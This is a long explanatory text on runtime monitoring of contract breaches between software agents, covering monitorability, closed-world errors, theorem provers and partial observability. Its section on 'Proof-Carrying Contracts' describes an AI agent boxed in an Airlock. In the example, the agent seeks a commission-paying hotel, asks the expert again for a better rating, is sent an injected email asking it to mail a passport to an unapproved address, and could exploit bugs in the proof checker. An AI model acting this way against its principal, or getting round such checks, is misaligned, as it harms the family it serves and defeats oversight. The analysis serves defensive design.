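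Undetermined verdicts are harder to combine than ordinary truth values. Suppose one clause requires the seller to deliver by step 5 and another forbids delivery before step 6. At step 1, each clause on its own is undetermined, but the seller is already certain to break one of them. A monitor that handles clauses independently, as the transition networks do, will detect the breach only when it happens. To avoid this, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, treat "inconclusive" as the lack of a verdict. For each part of a formula, they track the set of traces that would make it true and the set that would make it false. Their computer-checked proofs show that these sets determine the correct verdict for the whole formula.

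The three-valued definition also considers every continuation, even unrealistic ones. Bollig points out that classical runtime verification assumes the system could do anything next. With a model of the system, a monitor can exclude some continuations and decide earlier. If a report takes three steps to produce and the seller has not started by step 3, the monitor can tell that the seller will miss the deadline. The breach still occurs only at step 5, so the contract should specify whether the buyer may act before then.

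### Clauses that no amount of watching can settle

For some clauses, waiting longer never helps. The table compares four.

| Clause | Can a finite record prove a breach? | Can a finite record prove fulfilment? |
|---|---|---|
| Never resell the report | Yes, at the first resale | No |
| Deliver the report at some point | No | Yes, on delivery |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Deliver the report by step 5 | Yes | Yes |

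The ban on resale is a safety property, meaning that every violation shows up after finitely many steps. The duty to deliver at some point is a co-safety property, meaning that every fulfilment shows up after finitely many steps. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) notes that the only verdict a monitor can reach is "violated" for a pure safety property and "satisfied" for a pure co-safety property.

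*Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) uses the duty to answer every request as an example of a property that is not monitorable. Suppose the seller has answered nine of ten requests. This doesn't prove a breach, because the seller may still answer the tenth. Answering it wouldn't prove fulfilment either, because the seller may ignore the eleventh.

Bauer and colleagues call a trace ugly if no finite continuation leads to a definite verdict, and they call a clause monitorable if it has no ugly traces. A verdict on a monitorable clause therefore always remains possible, but it may never come. If a seller never resells the report, for example, the monitor stays at "undetermined" forever.

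Monitorability also doesn't guarantee that every breach can be detected. A clause might require the seller either to deliver at some point or to keep the buyer's deposit untouched forever. This clause has the same form as one of Bollig's examples and is monitorable, because a delivery at any time would prove compliance. But if the seller spends the deposit and never delivers, no finite record will prove the breach. A drafter who wants every breach to be detectable needs a clause that is a safety property.

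Clauses that can't be monitored are common. Bauer and colleagues tried to build monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a survey of real software specifications, and only 54 were monitorable. The other 43 produced single-state monitors that always output "inconclusive". The monitors for the 54 were small, even though in theory a monitor's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. According to *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, no simple check of a formula's syntax can always determine whether it is monitorable. An algorithm can, but it may be slow for long formulas.

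Adding a deadline usually solves the problem, as with a duty to deliver "eventually", but the deadline must be certain to arrive. If a seller's report is due before the buyer publishes its accounts, and the buyer never publishes them, the seller can put off the report indefinitely without breaching the contract.

### Fifteen deliveries out of 21

A percentage can leave the verdict open even when the record is complete and the clause looks precise. The text-message contract requires B to deliver 75% of A's messages. Suppose B has delivered 15 of the first 20, which is exactly 75%. The next message fails, and the rate drops to 15 of 21, or 71.4%. Whether B is now in breach depends on the period over which the contract computes the rate:

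- **From the start, checked after every message:** B is in breach. This is a harsh rule early on, because a single failure among the first three messages would also put B in breach.
- **Over a calendar month, checked at the end:** The verdict is undetermined. If B delivers the next three messages, it will be back at 75%, with 18 of 24.
- **Over the last 20 messages:** The first message drops out of the calculation. If B delivered that message, its rate is now 14 of 20, or 70%, and it is in breach. If that message failed, the rate is still 15 of 20 and B is not in breach.
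- **In separate blocks of 20:** B met its target in the first block. The failed message starts a new block, in which B can afford four more failures.

Under the monthly rule, the monitor can sometimes decide early. If A sends exactly 100 messages a month, B can fail to deliver up to 25 of them without breaching the contract. The 26th failure proves a breach and the 75th delivery proves fulfilment, even if weeks remain in the month. If A can send any number of messages, later results could still move the rate either way, so the monitor has to wait until the month ends. A contract that required 75% "in the long run" would not be monitorable, because future messages could always outweigh past ones.

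The choice also affects how much data the monitor must store. A monthly rate needs two counters, one for messages sent and one for messages delivered, while a rate over the last 20 messages needs the result of each of those 20. Modgil and colleagues mention a similar condition, which requires a temperature to stay above 23 degrees at least 90% of the time. To check it, a monitor would need to know the period over which the 90% is measured.

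### Assumptions behind full observability

Even a complete list of events can lead to a wrong verdict if some entries are false. If B forges one delivery record, its recorded rate rises from 15 of 21 to 16 of 21, or 76.2%, and the monitor no longer detects a breach under the rule that checks the rate after every message.

The monitor also has to know who controls each account. Suppose the seller gives the report to another agent that it secretly controls, and that agent resells the report. The record contains the sale, but the sale appears to come from an unrelated agent that the contract doesn't bind.

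To check deadlines reliably, a monitor needs events to be timed by the same clock. In Bollig's account of real-time monitoring, the observer sees the same timestamps as the system, which is reasonable if the agents share a clock or events are timestamped centrally. Otherwise, a late message could appear to meet the ten-minute rule. For example, if A sends a message at noon and C receives it at 12:11, but C's clock is two minutes slow, C would record the arrival at 12:09.

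Finally, the parties must define their terms the same way. "Delivered" could mean that the network accepted the message, that it reached C's phone, or that C opened it. If A and B use different definitions, they can reach opposite verdicts from the same record. If A sends a message at 23:55 on the last day of the month and it arrives at 00:03, they also have to agree on which month it belongs to.

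## What a theorem prover can and cannot prove about a breach

A theorem prover is a program that searches for, or checks, a logical derivation of a statement from given premises. Oren and colleagues suggested in 2004 that a monitor could use one to police contracts. If the contract is in a formal language such as LCR and the environment is fully observable, they wrote, a monitor could easily detect any violated obligation, perhaps with a theorem prover. This is true if four premises hold:

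- The contract is formal.
- The monitor knows every relevant fact.
- What the monitor takes to be facts are true.
- The search for a proof ends.

Full observability supplies the facts, provided the records are accurate. The contract must still be translated into formal logic, and a theorem prover does not check the translation against the original. If the translation omits an exception, the prover can return a valid proof that a seller is in breach even though the original contract excuses the seller.

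### Four outcomes of a proof attempt

A prover needs three kinds of premises to decide whether a breach occurred. The contract supplies the clauses, and the evidence supplies the facts of the case. A background theory supplies general truths about the marketplace, such as the order of the steps on its clock. The prover tries to derive "breach" from these premises and, separately, "no breach". Each attempt can succeed or fail, so there are four possible outcomes.

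| Does "breach" follow? | Does "no breach" follow? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The agent is in breach |
| No | Yes | The agent is not in breach |
| No | No | The evidence leaves the question open |
| Yes | Yes | The premises contradict one another |

Take the market report clause, (paid, O(delivered), step5). For a single order, it becomes a definition of breach:

breach ↔ (∃s ≤ 5: Pay(s)) ∧ ¬(∃t ≤ 5: Deliver(t))

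The symbol ↔ means "if and only if", and ∃ means "there is". The seller is in breach exactly when there is a payment at some step up to 5 and no delivery at any step up to 5. Suppose a complete record shows a payment at step 2 and no delivery at any step. The proof is short:

1. The buyer paid at step 2, so there is a payment by step 5.
2. The seller did not deliver at step 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.
3. The clock has no other steps up to 5, so there is no delivery by step 5.
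4. By the definition, the seller is in breach.

Line 3 comes from the background theory. The proof would fail without it, because the seller could have delivered at a step that the evidence doesn't list.

Now delete the record of step 4. The evidence still shows the payment at step 2 and no delivery at steps 1, 2, 3 and 5. Two histories fit it:

- **History A:** The seller delivers at step 4 and is not in breach.
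- **History B:** Nothing happens at step 4, and the seller is in breach.

In logic, a model of a set of premises is a situation in which they are all true. A valid proof can establish only what is true in every model. History A and History B are both models, but only History B contains a breach, so a theorem prover can prove neither "breach" nor "no breach". A faster prover or a longer search would make no difference, and a monitor that doesn't use logic faces the same two possible histories.

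Some gaps don't affect the verdict. If the remaining record showed a delivery at step 3, "no breach" would follow whatever happened at step 4. A prover can also fill some gaps from indirect evidence. Suppose the report is a single printed copy, a camera shows it in the seller's office at step 5, and the background theory includes a rule that a delivered copy stays with the buyer. The prover can then derive that the seller did not deliver at step 4, and so prove the breach again. The one-flag algorithm of Alechina and colleagues can't do this, because it only reads whether the report arrived. The main advantage of theorem proving over simpler monitors is that it can combine scattered facts.

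### Treating the unknown as false

Many programs never return "open" because they make the closed-world assumption that whatever is not known to be true is false. This works well for a train timetable, where an unlisted train does not run. The event calculus and the electronic institution of Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira both make this assumption.

The assumption makes the program treat "no known delivery" at the missing step as "no delivery", so it reports a breach. This is correct in history B but wrong in history A. With a ban on resale, the program can instead miss a real breach. If the seller resells the report at step 4 and the record of that step is missing, the program concludes that there was no resale and finds no breach.

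The direction of the error depends on what the unseen event would have shown.

| Unseen event | Closed-world verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The seller delivers on time | Breach | No breach |
| The buyer pays, and the seller never delivers | No breach | Breach |
| The seller resells the report despite the ban | No breach | Breach |
| The buyer consents to a resale that the monitor sees | Breach | No breach |

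A closed-world monitor with gaps in its records can report a false breach when the missing event would have cleared the agent, and can miss a real breach when the missing event would have incriminated it. The monitor is therefore neither sound nor complete. The first two rows show both errors on the same clause.

The assumption is safe for complete records. If a bank's ledger lists every payment into the seller's account, a payment missing from the ledger did not reach the account. A designer can apply the assumption to the ledger without assuming that delivery records are complete. The parties can also make the assumption true by definition if they agree to treat the institution's records as decisive, but a seller whose delivery was not recorded may then lose the dispute.

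### Searches that may never end

The definition of breach above is in first-order logic, a language for making statements about all or some of the objects in a domain. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no program can decide, for every statement in this language, whether it is provable. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. If a monitor's prover has found nothing after an hour, the monitor can't tell in general whether to keep waiting. If it then reports "no breach", it makes the closed-world mistake about proofs by treating a proof it hasn't found as one that doesn't exist.

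The report clause avoids this problem because it involves only five steps. A program can use one true-or-false variable for payment and one for delivery at each step, which gives ten variables and 1,024 combinations to check one by one. Any contract with a fixed, finite number of agents, goods and steps can be reduced to such variables, so the search always ends. But the drafter of such a contract can't express some rules, such as those about an unlimited number of future orders.

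A program can use a satisfiability solver, instead of listing combinations, to check whether all the premises can be true together with "breach" and whether they can all be true together with "no breach". If only the first is possible, the breach is proved. If both are possible, as with the missing step, whether a breach occurred remains open, and the solver returns a history for each case, like A and B. If neither is possible, the premises contradict one another.

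Satisfiability can still take a long time to decide. A program can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Many researchers assumed that the worst cases take exponential time, until an algorithm from OpenAI refuted this Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time for n variables as roughly 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n), with an unspecified constant multiplying the exponent. The exponent therefore grows only slightly more slowly than n. With that constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the factor multiplying n is 1 at 65,536 variables and still 0.75 at 2⁶⁴ variables. The P versus NP question, whether satisfiability has a polynomial-time algorithm, remains open. For a finite contract, the obstacle is therefore computing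 time, and a dispute over a few missing records should take little of it to check.

### What actions leave unchanged

Suppose the buyer pays at step 2 and changes its delivery address at step 3. Any trader would say the seller still owes the report at step 5, but this doesn't follow in classical logic, because no premise rules out that a change of address cancels the order. This difficulty didn't show up in the simple definition of breach, which mentioned only payments and deliveries. A realistic contract also lets the buyer release the seller or assign the duty to someone else, so the prover has to show that the duty was still in force at the deadline.

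John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. A drafter could write a separate premise for each fact that each action leaves unchanged, but 20 kinds of action and 30 kinds of fact would require up to 600 premises.

Default reasoning replaces all of these with one rule, built into the event calculus, that a fact persists unless something is known to have ended it. Its conclusions are provisional, however. If a message later shows that the buyer released the seller at step 4, the program has to withdraw its finding of breach, whereas a classical proof from true premises never has to be withdrawn when new premises arrive. An irreversible penalty is therefore a poor match for a finding that rests on a default.

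Defaults can also weaken the closed-world assumption. By default, a rule might treat an unlogged delivery as not having happened, unless the log was down at the time. In history A, this rule protects the seller only if the program has a record of the outage.

Another way to handle missing facts is abduction, which means looking for hypotheses that would explain the observations. If the buyer quotes figures from the report at step 6, a delivery at step 4 would explain it, but so would a copy borrowed from another customer. Hypotheses found this way still need evidence.

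### When the evidence contradicts itself

Suppose the seller's server log shows a delivery at step 4, and the buyer's mail log shows that nothing arrived. If a monitor enters both as facts, its premises include Deliver(4) and ¬Deliver(4), and classical logic allows it to derive any statement from them. From Deliver(4), it follows that either the seller delivered at step 4 or the buyer owes the seller a million pounds. Since ¬Deliver(4) rules out the delivery, the buyer owes a million pounds. By the same two inferences, the monitor can derive a breach of every other contract in the marketplace.

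The simplest remedy is to give the prover each report as a statement about what a log shows. "The server log shows a delivery" and "the mail log shows no delivery" can both be true. The prover then returns "open" until the contract or the background theory specifies which log prevails.

A logic can also keep the contradiction from spreading. *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and Ji, 2026) presents MONIR, a language for checking designs against technical standards when documents, simulations and expert notes may disagree. MONIR stores evidence for a fact separately from evidence against it, so each fact can have evidence for it, against it, both or neither. These are the four outcomes of a proof attempt, applied to a single fact.

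In the dispute over the report, there is evidence both for and against delivery, so MONIR marks the duty to deliver as both fulfilled and violated. The payment is undisputed because the only evidence is that it was made. If both logs were missing, MONIR would mark the duty "unknown" rather than "violated", which avoids the closed-world error. If evidence of the payment were missing too, MONIR would mark the rule that creates the duty "pending". MONIR also flags conclusions that depend on conflicting evidence, and a separate policy turns all these marks into an overall report.

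This shows a policing agent exactly where the conflict is, but somebody still has to decide which log to believe. Yang and colleagues prove that a program can evaluate fixed evidence in polynomial time. Some questions about which verdicts are possible after filling in the missing facts are much harder, in the same class as satisfiability.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

A prover can also check actions before they happen. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an AI agent to prove that each action will keep the contract before taking it. The agent runs inside the Airlock, an isolated environment that controls all its tools. To use a tool, the agent submits a request with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Airlock itself determines which statement needs proving, checks the proof, and runs the tool only if the proof is valid.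 Otherwise it returns the reason, and the agent can correct the proof or try something else. This is a form of regimentation, since the agent can't act without a valid proof. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, introduced by George Necula in 1997, in which the untrusted party does the hard work of finding a proof and the trusted party only has to check it.

The agent may see only part of the situation, so its proof has to cover every state that would look the same to it. Let v be what the agent sees. C(s) means that state s complies with the contract, and D(s, s′) means that, according to the tool's model, the requested call could pass through state s′ if it starts in s. Leaving aside changes while the proof is being prepared and checked, the agent must prove that

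for every s with View(s) = v and C(s): (∃s′: D(s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′: D(s, s′) → C(s′))

where ∀ means "for every". The second half requires every state that the call could pass through to comply. The first half requires the model to cover the call at all. Without it, a call that the model doesn't describe would have no outcomes to check and would pass automatically.

#### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Three constraints apply throughout:

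- The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the designated consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock holds the passport and a €300 fee for the agency. The agency receives the fee once its agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

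The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement to be proved is false and the Airlock rejects the request. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the contract fixes the first answer. It then books the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for €900. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unapproved address, and the Airlock rejects that request too. Neither rejection depends on recognising the commission as a conflict of interest or the email as an attack. An early claim for the €300 fails because the visa is still pending. When the visa arrives, the agent proves that the work is complete and the agency gets paid, with no further approval from the family.

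Proofs are harder when some facts are hidden from the agent. Suppose a request to book the Aurora had timed out and the agent couldn't see whether the booking went through. It would have to show that its next booking fits the budget in both cases, so it could spend at most €1,100 more. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a timeout does not show that no matching record exists. An agent that assumed otherwise would make the closed-world error and could overspend the family's budget.

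#### The guarantee and its assumptions

The main theorem states that the contract's constraints hold at every instant from the contract's start until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The contract starts in a compliant state. Each accepted proof covers every compliant state that matches what the agent saw. The actual state is one of these, so the call passes only through compliant states, and the next operation also starts from a compliant state.

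This basic result needs the first four assumptions in the table. The next two extend it from the Airlock's records to the real world. The last one lets the same justification apply to any agent, including a malicious one.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a "proof" that €2,500 is within the budget |
| The tool models include everything a call can lead to | A hotel can raise its price during a booking, and the model leaves this out |
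| The Airlock's control routine starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant between calls | The routine leaves too little time to close the contract by day 30 |
| The Airlock runs as designed | Someone swaps the hotel's name after the proof check |
| The records describe the world correctly | The records show at most €900 committed, but the hotel charges €950 |
| The clauses express what the parties want | The three hotels are in different countries, which no clause forbids |
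| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has a second copy of the passport and emails it |

The theorem's guarantee depends on these assumptions, and several of them are claims about hotels, banks and software operators that no proof about the contract can establish. Ciliberto and colleagues propose recording, before the parties sign, who is responsible for each assumption. They have checked the theory in Lean but have not measured how often agents find the proofs in time or how much useful work the Airlock would block.

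The guarantee also covers only what the agent does. The Airlock can stop a forbidden booking but can't make the agency arrange the trip. If the agency does nothing, the contract closes by its deadline and the refund procedure runs.

#### An appointed expert for vague terms

Whether a hotel suits a family is too vague to express as a formula. The parties therefore appoint an expert when they sign, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. Its verdict counts as true under the contract. This is the same solution as naming an appraiser to judge whether a report is adequate, except that an agent also can't keep asking until it gets the answer it wants.

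The agent can prove that the recorded rating is at least 7, but not that the hotel is good. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating from the model, so Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the expert on borderline and adversarial examples before signing.

#### Who bears the cost of a missing fact

The Airlock allows an action only if the action is proven to comply in every case that fits the evidence, so an unknown fact blocks it. A sound monitor requires the same standard of proof before it reports a breach, so an unknown fact leads to no finding.

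Because the record of step 4 is missing, a buyer that pays in advance and has to prove a breach to get a refund gets nothing back, even in history B, where the seller never delivered. If an Airlock instead holds the price until the seller proves delivery, the seller gets nothing, even in history A, where it delivered on time. Holding the money in escrow moves the loss from the buyer to the seller but doesn't reveal what happened at step 4.

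A rejected request is not evidence of wrongdoing, because the tool models may allow for outcomes that never occur in practice, and a harmless action can then fail the test. Ciliberto and colleagues show that no weaker test would be safe with the same models and observations. Reducing false rejections would therefore require better models or more observation.

### What AI provers change

When Oren and colleagues wrote in 2004, finding a long formal proof took expert labour. AI has since removed much of that labour. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Sutherland's *Verification files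 for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independently written checker checked the entire proof in less than half an hour.

The proofs in the travel contract are trivial by comparison. Systems this strong should make it practical to require a proof for each action, at least when a proof exists and the agent has time to find it. They also help a monitor reason about long contracts and scattered records, because a search that used to run out of time may now end with a proof or with two histories that show the question is open.

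As provers improve, more depends on the checker being correct. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities, including in the part of Lean that checks proofs, and cites two August 2026 reports of such bugs. An agent with €300 at stake has a reason to look for them. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which has a proof that mistakes in its code can't cause it to accept a contradiction. De Moura still doesn't consider that checker bulletproof, because the compiler that builds it could contain bugs. The Airlock would therefore be safer if it required several checkers to agree.

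A valid proof can also prove the wrong statement. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to a Xena project blog post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that had it doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. A seller could similarly offer a valid proof that it met a weaker clause than the one it signed. The Airlock prevents this by writing the statement itself, and a policing agent that accepts proofs from the parties should do the same.

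None of this supplies missing facts. Sutherland found that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Claude didn't need to observe anything in the world to find it. A proof of breach also needs premises such as "the buyer paid at step 2" and "the seller did not deliver at step 4". If histories consistent with the remaining evidence disagree about one of these facts, reasoning from that evidence can't recover it. If an AI system adds the missing premise because it seems likely, Lean will still accept a valid proof that uses it, since Lean checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

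Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and a policing agent could publish a similar list of the records behind a finding of breach, so that the accused agent can contest specific records. A prover can also identify which record is missing. Without the evidence from step 4, the prover can still prove that the seller is in breach if and only if it did not deliver at that step. The policing agent can then request the buyer's mail log for step 4, since the logs for the other steps won't help.

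## When the observations do not settle whether a breach occurred

If the buyer has deleted the mail log, the policing agent has to decide whether a breach occurred from the evidence it already has. Whether it can do so depends on which other sequences of events would have left the same evidence.

Alechina and colleagues make this precise by giving a monitor a fixed set of yes-or-no queries, which it can ask about every state of the environment. Two states are indistinguishable if every query has the same answer in both. Two traces are indistinguishable if their first states are indistinguishable, their second states are too, and so on to the end. Observability is partial when some traces that differ are nevertheless indistinguishable. The verdict on a trace depends on all the possible traces that match it in this way, including the trace itself:

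- **Breach** if all of them contain a breach.
- **No breach** if none of them does.
- **Undetermined** if some do and some don't.

A monitor can report a breach if every trace that matches its observations contains one, even if the traces differ in every other way. Suppose the evidence fits only two traces, and the seller resells its exclusive report to one rival in the first and to a different rival in the second. The monitor can report a breach without knowing who bought the report. Under partial observability, a verdict can remain undetermined after the deadline, even though no later event could change the correct answer.

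### A camera that cannot tell 60 from 70 mph

In the example that Alechina and colleagues use, a car passes positions 1, 2 and 3 on a ring road with a limit of 60 mph. Its speed at position 2 can be 60, 70 or 80. The clause is

(p1, F(p2 ∧ (s70 ∨ s80)), p3)

where p1 means that the car is at position 1 and s70 means that it is travelling at 70 mph. The monitor has four queries. Three of them ask whether the car is at each position, and the fourth asks whether its speed is "60 or 70". It has no query that separates those two speeds.

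| Speed at position 2 | Answer to "60 or 70?" | Speeds that match | Correct answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Yes | 60, 70 | No breach | Undetermined |
| 70 | Yes | 60, 70 | Breach | Undetermined |
| 80 | No | 80 | Breach | Breach |

The monitor is sound because it flags only drivers who were speeding, but incomplete because it misses every car going 70 mph. It also never clears anyone, so a driver who keeps to the limit gets the same verdict as one who exceeds it by 10 mph.

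Waiting doesn't settle whether these drivers were speeding. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) considers both the monitorability of Bauer and colleagues and a weaker kind. A clause is weakly monitorable if at least one course of events leads to a definite verdict. For a single trip past this camera, the speed limit is only weakly monitorable. A car at 80 gets a definite verdict, but once a car has passed at 60 or 70, no later observation will show which.

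Alechina and colleagues call a monitor perfect for a clause if no possible trace leaves the clause undetermined, and imperfect otherwise. The same camera would be perfect if the limit were 70, because the two speeds it confuses would both be legal. It would also be perfect for the 60 limit on a road where no car ever travels at 70. Even a camera that measured speed to the nearest mile per hour would be imperfect for a clause that required drivers to have insurance. Whether a monitor is good enough therefore depends on the clause and the set of possible traces.

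A designer can guarantee a perfect monitor by choosing queries that determine whether the clause's condition, its deadline, and the required or forbidden state hold. Adding queries never increases the number of undetermined traces, but it does not always reduce it. For example, a query about the car's colour would not help the monitor tell 60 from 70.

### Why no monitor can be right about both traces

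The difficulty at 60 and 70 mph has nothing to do with how the monitor reasons, as a short argument shows:

1. A monitor's verdict depends only on its observations.
2. Two possible traces produce the same observations.
3. One of them contains a breach and the other does not.
4. The monitor therefore gives the same verdict on both, and if that verdict is "breach" or "no breach", it is wrong about one of them.

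If a trace with a breach and a trace without one produce the same observations, even a more intelligent monitor can't tell them apart, because the observations contain no detail that distinguishes them. Guessing doesn't help either. A monitor that reports a breach with a probability of 70% will be right 70% of the time when there was a breach and 30% of the time when there wasn't. The two figures add up to 100% whatever probability it uses.

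Deadlines and sabotage make matters worse. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, study monitors that combine reports from several sources while an adversary can block or delay messages but can't forge them. Suppose two shopping agents share a budget of €2,000, and the first reports that it has spent €1,200. The monitor hears nothing from the second. That agent may have spent €900, in which case somebody blocked its report, or it may have spent nothing and had nothing to report. For breaches that come to light only by combining events from at least two sources, Kekatos and colleagues prove that no monitor can do all of the following:

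- avoid both false accusations and false all-clears,
- always give a definite verdict, and
- always answer by its deadline.

The proof compares two cases that look identical to the monitor at every moment, like those of the second shopping agent. A monitor that must answer on time and not be wrong therefore needs "undetermined" as a third verdict. The theorem doesn't apply if the monitor can wait indefinitely, or if there is a reliable limit on how long messages take. If every report arrived within a minute, the monitor could conclude after a minute's silence that the second agent had spent nothing.

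### Background knowledge that rules out a trace

The argument also fails if one of the two traces could not have happened. If a limiter holds the car to 60 mph, a monitor with access to that fact can discard the trace at 70 and clear the driver, even with the same camera.

In *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) give the monitor an explicit assumption about which traces are possible. In one of their examples, a clause requires event *a* (say, an inspection) within the first 10 time units and forbids event *b* (say, a leak) during the first 20. The monitor can observe inspections but not leaks, so without an assumption it could never confirm that the agent had complied. The assumption is that no leak occurs in the first time unit or within 10 units of an inspection.

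Suppose the monitor sees an inspection at time 0, another between 6 and 7, and a third between 15 and 16. The first rules out a leak until time 10, the second until at least 16, and the third until at least 25. At time 16, the monitor can therefore report that the agent has complied, although it can't see leaks and doesn't know exactly when two of the inspections took place.

Their monitors have a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", for observations that contradict the assumption. This helps only when a violation of the assumption shows up in the observations. If a leak did occur soon after an inspection, the observations would not show it, and the monitor would wrongly clear the agent. The parties should therefore agree on such assumptions when they sign the contract, because a false one can decide a dispute without anybody noticing.

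### Breaches that come to light later

Two traces that look alike today may look different next week. Engineers have studied this possibility since the 1990s for machines with faults that no sensor detects directly. They model the machine as a discrete-event system, which moves from state to state through a sequence of events, some of them unobservable. The system is diagnosable if every fault gives itself away within a fixed number of steps. Bollig, who credits the concept to a 1995 paper by Sampath and colleagues, writes the condition for a delay of D steps as

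G(e → Xᴰ K P e)

Here e means that a fault occurs, G means "at every step", Xᴰ means "D steps later", and P means "at this step or an earlier one". K means that the observer knows something, meaning it is true in every possible trace with the same observations. The formula requires that, D steps after any fault, every trace that fits the observations contains a fault.

The same definition applies to breaches. Suppose a seller might secretly resell an exclusive report, and an honest seller's trace always looks ordinary. The table adapts four small systems that Bollig uses to illustrate the definition.

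| What happens after a secret resale | When can the monitor establish the breach? |
|---|---|
| The report's figures appear in public two steps later | After two steps |
| Nothing that the monitor can see | Never |
| The marketplace log is blank at the step of the resale, and only then | Immediately |
| The figures appear in public eventually, but there is no limit on how long this takes | Eventually, but not within any fixed time |

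The blank log entry helps only a monitor that can count the steps. If the monitor received only the non-blank entries, it would see no sign of the resale.

A fixed delay also lets the monitor clear honest sellers. Bollig proves that a single monitor can detect every fault within D steps if and only if it can also confirm, D steps later, that no fault had occurred. If the figures always appear after two steps, an ordinary record at step 10 proves that there was no resale up to step 8. A marketplace could safely return the seller's deposit two steps after the ban ends. If the figures can take any length of time to appear, the monitor will eventually catch every resale but can never clear an honest seller.

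This equivalence no longer holds when several monitors work separately. Suppose two markets each have their own monitor, and the figures from a resold report always surface in one of the two markets. One of the monitors is then certain to detect the resale, but neither can clear an honest seller by itself, because the figures might have surfaced in the other market.

Before anyone signs a contract, a designer with a model of the marketplace can check whether a monitor could catch every breach within D steps without false alarms. This is impossible exactly when the system has two traces with the same observations, one with a breach at least D steps ago and one with no breach. A monitor would have to give both traces the same verdict, so it would either raise a false alarm or fail to report the breach in time. Bollig shows that a program can determine in polynomial time whether such a pair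 exists.

A marketplace is opaque when every breach looks like honest behaviour, which would benefit a dishonest seller. Computer scientists usually study opacity as a way to protect secrets. Opacity is stronger than a failure of diagnosability, which requires only one breach that can stay hidden. It is also harder to check, since Bollig shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete and therefore at least as hard as satisfiability.

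Reporting delays can prevent an observer from diagnosing a fault that it could otherwise diagnose. Wang, Baldi and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations*, give the example of an air heater. One sensor detects dust, the fan then fails without any sensor registering it, and another sensor detects overheating one step later. Suppose the observer has three steps after the failure to identify it. If readings arrive up to two steps late, the observer will have the overheating reading in time. If they can be three steps late, it may have only the dust reading, which it could also have received before the fan failed. It can then predict the failure but can't tell whether it has already happened. A deadline for ruling on a breach likewise has to allow for both the time a breach takes to show and the longest reporting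 delay.

### Accepting some wrong verdicts

A marketplace that can't wait and has no useful background knowledge can still accept verdicts that are sometimes wrong. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) presents monitors that always return true or false, with a level of confidence. They work on systems that behave like a finite Markov chain, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state, even if those probabilities are unknown.

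Those monitors replace the "don't know yet" that comes from an unfinished trace. Probability can also fill gaps in the part of the trace that has already happened. According to *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026), Stoller and colleagues did this for programs that a monitor only samples, in one of the oldest papers on partial observability in runtime verification. They used a statistical model of the program to estimate what happened between samples, then computed the probability that the run satisfied the requirement.

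This makes the errors measurable, but it doesn't refute the impossibility argument, because the monitor is still wrong about one of the two traces. Suppose 90 of every 100 cars that the camera classes as "60 or 70" are travelling at 60. A monitor that clears them all will be wrong about 10 drivers, and one that accuses them all will be wrong about 90. The first policy may be acceptable, but if the marketplace wanted to penalise the 10 travelling at 70, it couldn't identify them from the percentages.

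### One sighting proves a resale but not a missing delivery

The burden that hidden events place on a monitor depends on the type of clause. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, define the verdicts for a monitor that sees some of the agents' actions and misses others:

| | The monitor sees the action | It doesn't see the action, and some actions are hidden | It sees every action, and this one is not among them |
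|---|---|---|---|
| **Obligation** | Fulfilled | Unknown | Violated |
| **Prohibition** | Violated | Unknown | Fulfilled |

Seeing an action once is enough to show that an obligation was met or a prohibition was broken, whatever else happened. To prove that the seller failed to deliver, however, the monitor must show that it missed no relevant action. In Criado and Such's model, each agent performs exactly one action at a time. The monitor can therefore check that it missed nothing by comparing the number of actions it saw with the number of agents, but it can't rely on such a simple count in a real marketplace.

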